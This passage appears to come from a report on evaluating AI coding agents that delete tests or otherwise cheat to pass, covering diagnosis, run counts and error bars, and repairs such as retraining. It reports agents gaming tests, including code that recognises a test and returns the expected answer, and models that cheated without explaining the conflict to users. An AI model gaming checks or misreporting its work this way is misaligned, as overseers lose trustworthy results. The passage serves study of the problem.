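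Evaluators can look for this shared cause directly. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures how well a model can tell evaluations from real use when asked to. It adds that suspicion prompted by the task itself may not invalidate the result, because the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated the email to investors, distinguish a model that notices the setting is artificial from one that works out what the test is for, and only the second has a clear way to game the test.

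The evaluator would do better to find evidence with a different weakness, for example by making the test files read-only and seeing whether the agent finds another way to pass. When Zhong and colleagues did this, some agents still passed by writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. An agent that believed the tests were out of date would have little reason to do that.

The agent's final report also helps with the diagnosis. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 70 of them. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never clearly explained the conflict. Kimi's reports fit a misreading of priorities better than Gemini's do, although both models had recognised the conflict in their reasoning every time.

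### How many runs are enough

The agent deleted tests in 12 percent of runs. The usual formula for the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off, gives

√[0.12 × 0.88 / 200] ≈ 2.3 percentage points

and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7.5 to 16.5 percent. This treats the 200 runs as independent, which they aren't, since ten runs share each project. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the runs of each task first and calculating the standard error from those averages. Here that gives

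√[(0.069 + 0.040/10) / 20] ≈ 6.1 percentage points

where 0.069 is the variance between projects and 0.040 the variance between runs of the same project. The interval now stretches from about 0 to 24 percent, and even that is rough with only 20 projects. On one real reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

The right standard error depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider range of similar questions. If the evaluator cares only about these 20 projects, only the variation between runs matters, and the standard error is 1.4 points. For similar projects in general, it is 6.1 points. The usual formula gives 2.3 points, which is too large for the first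 purpose and too small for the second.

Unlimited extra runs on the same projects would reduce the 6.1 only to 5.9, whereas running 200 different projects once each would reduce it to about 2.3. But with one run per project, the evaluator could not have seen the agent fail repeatedly on the same projects, so the best design for estimating a failure rate is a poor one for diagnosing the failure. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under study.

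If the developer makes a repair and the agent then deletes nothing in n independent runs, the 95 percent upper bound on its deletion rate is about 3/n, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of deleting nothing. For 200 runs, the bound is 1.5 percent. The bound is looser for projects that weren't tested, because runs on the same project are correlated. If deletion depended entirely on the project, the 200 runs would count as only 20, one for each project, and the bound would be about 15 percent.

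The same applies to the two Claude models that never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment. Each completed 120 runs, so the upper bound on its cheating rate is 2.5 percent for those tasks. For similar tasks the bound rises to about 15 percent, because the experiment used only 20 tasks. Neither bound applies to other kinds of work, where the rate can be very different. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of short programming problems with one altered test, and on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects altered in the same way.

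Comparisons often need more runs than people expect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 6 percent in the share of runs where the agent deletes tests, the evaluator needs about 350 independent runs in each condition. On the three worst projects, where the agent deleted tests in 73 percent of runs, about 25 runs in each condition would be enough to detect a fall by half. The evaluator must rerun both conditions, because projects chosen for their high counts would probably show slightly fewer deletions on a rerun even if nothing had changed. The result will apply only to those three projects.

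Official guidance now recommends much of this. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, tells evaluators to run several trials per item, to choose the number of items by power analysis (the kind of calculation in the previous paragraph), and to report standard errors or intervals. It is mainly about tests of ability, and leaves out evaluations of agents and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The invented case involves both, though the guidance says that many of its practices also apply to evaluations of agents.

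Researchers have partly filled the gap. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates an agent's variation between runs from differences between tasks and from uncertainty in the estimate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and concluded that reported improvements of 2 to 3 percentage points may be noise.

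### Choosing a repair

The developer may not need an exact probability. Suppose leaving an unintended target in place would be five times as bad as having to retrain the agent. If retraining would remove the target, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the agent has such a target is above 20 percent. The figures of 92, 71 and even 36 percent all justify retraining. If leaving the target in place were only 1.25 times as bad as retraining, the threshold would be 80 percent, and it would matter a great deal whether the third finding counted.

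Rerunning the task or combining several runs helps against noise, but it can backfire if the errors were misdiagnosed as noise. Suppose an agent solves a hard task honestly in 10 percent of runs and passes by deleting the tests in 70 percent. A developer who keeps the first passing run will end up with one that deleted the tests seven times out of eight.

Clearer instructions are easy to try and sometimes very effective. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems from 92 to 1 percent, but on tasks from real projects a similar change only cut it from 66 to 54 percent. Letting the model stop and ask for human help on those tasks cut it to 9 percent, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating far less. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating without eliminating it, and that most models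 cheated more as tasks became harder. A prompt that works on easy tasks may therefore fail on harder ones. Even when a prompt does stop the cheating, that doesn't prove the agent had made a mistake, as with Grok 4 and the strongest shutdown instruction.

Retraining can remove an unintended target, much as more varied levels did in CoinRun, but it can also damage the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared four methods on a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat. All four brought cheating below 20 percent. Two of them, penalising detected cheating and filtering it out of the earlier training data, preserved the model's real ability. The other two, which changed the prompt during training, did not, and the stricter one reduced the model's real score to zero. All four methods require a way to detect cheating. Evidence from larger models is thinner. Anthropic hypothesises that updated training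 environments caused the decline in biased reasoning across its models.

| Verdict | Repair that should work | Repair that will not | Cost of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rerun the task and check the results with tests the agent cannot edit | Rewording the request, since nothing in it caused the deletion | If the agent has an unintended target, choosing the runs that pass selects the ones in which it cheated |
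| Repeatable mistake | Tell the agent to leave failing tests in place and report them, or teach it the skill it lacks | Rerunning or voting, since most runs on the affected projects repeat the mistake | If the agent has an unintended target, it may stop deleting tests and pass by another route while the developer believes the problem is solved |
| Unintended target | Correct the reward, or train on tasks where passing the tests and writing correct code require different actions | Blocking deletion alone, or making the agent more capable | If it was a mistake, the developer pays for retraining and risks damaging the agent's abilities when a clearer instruction would have been enough |
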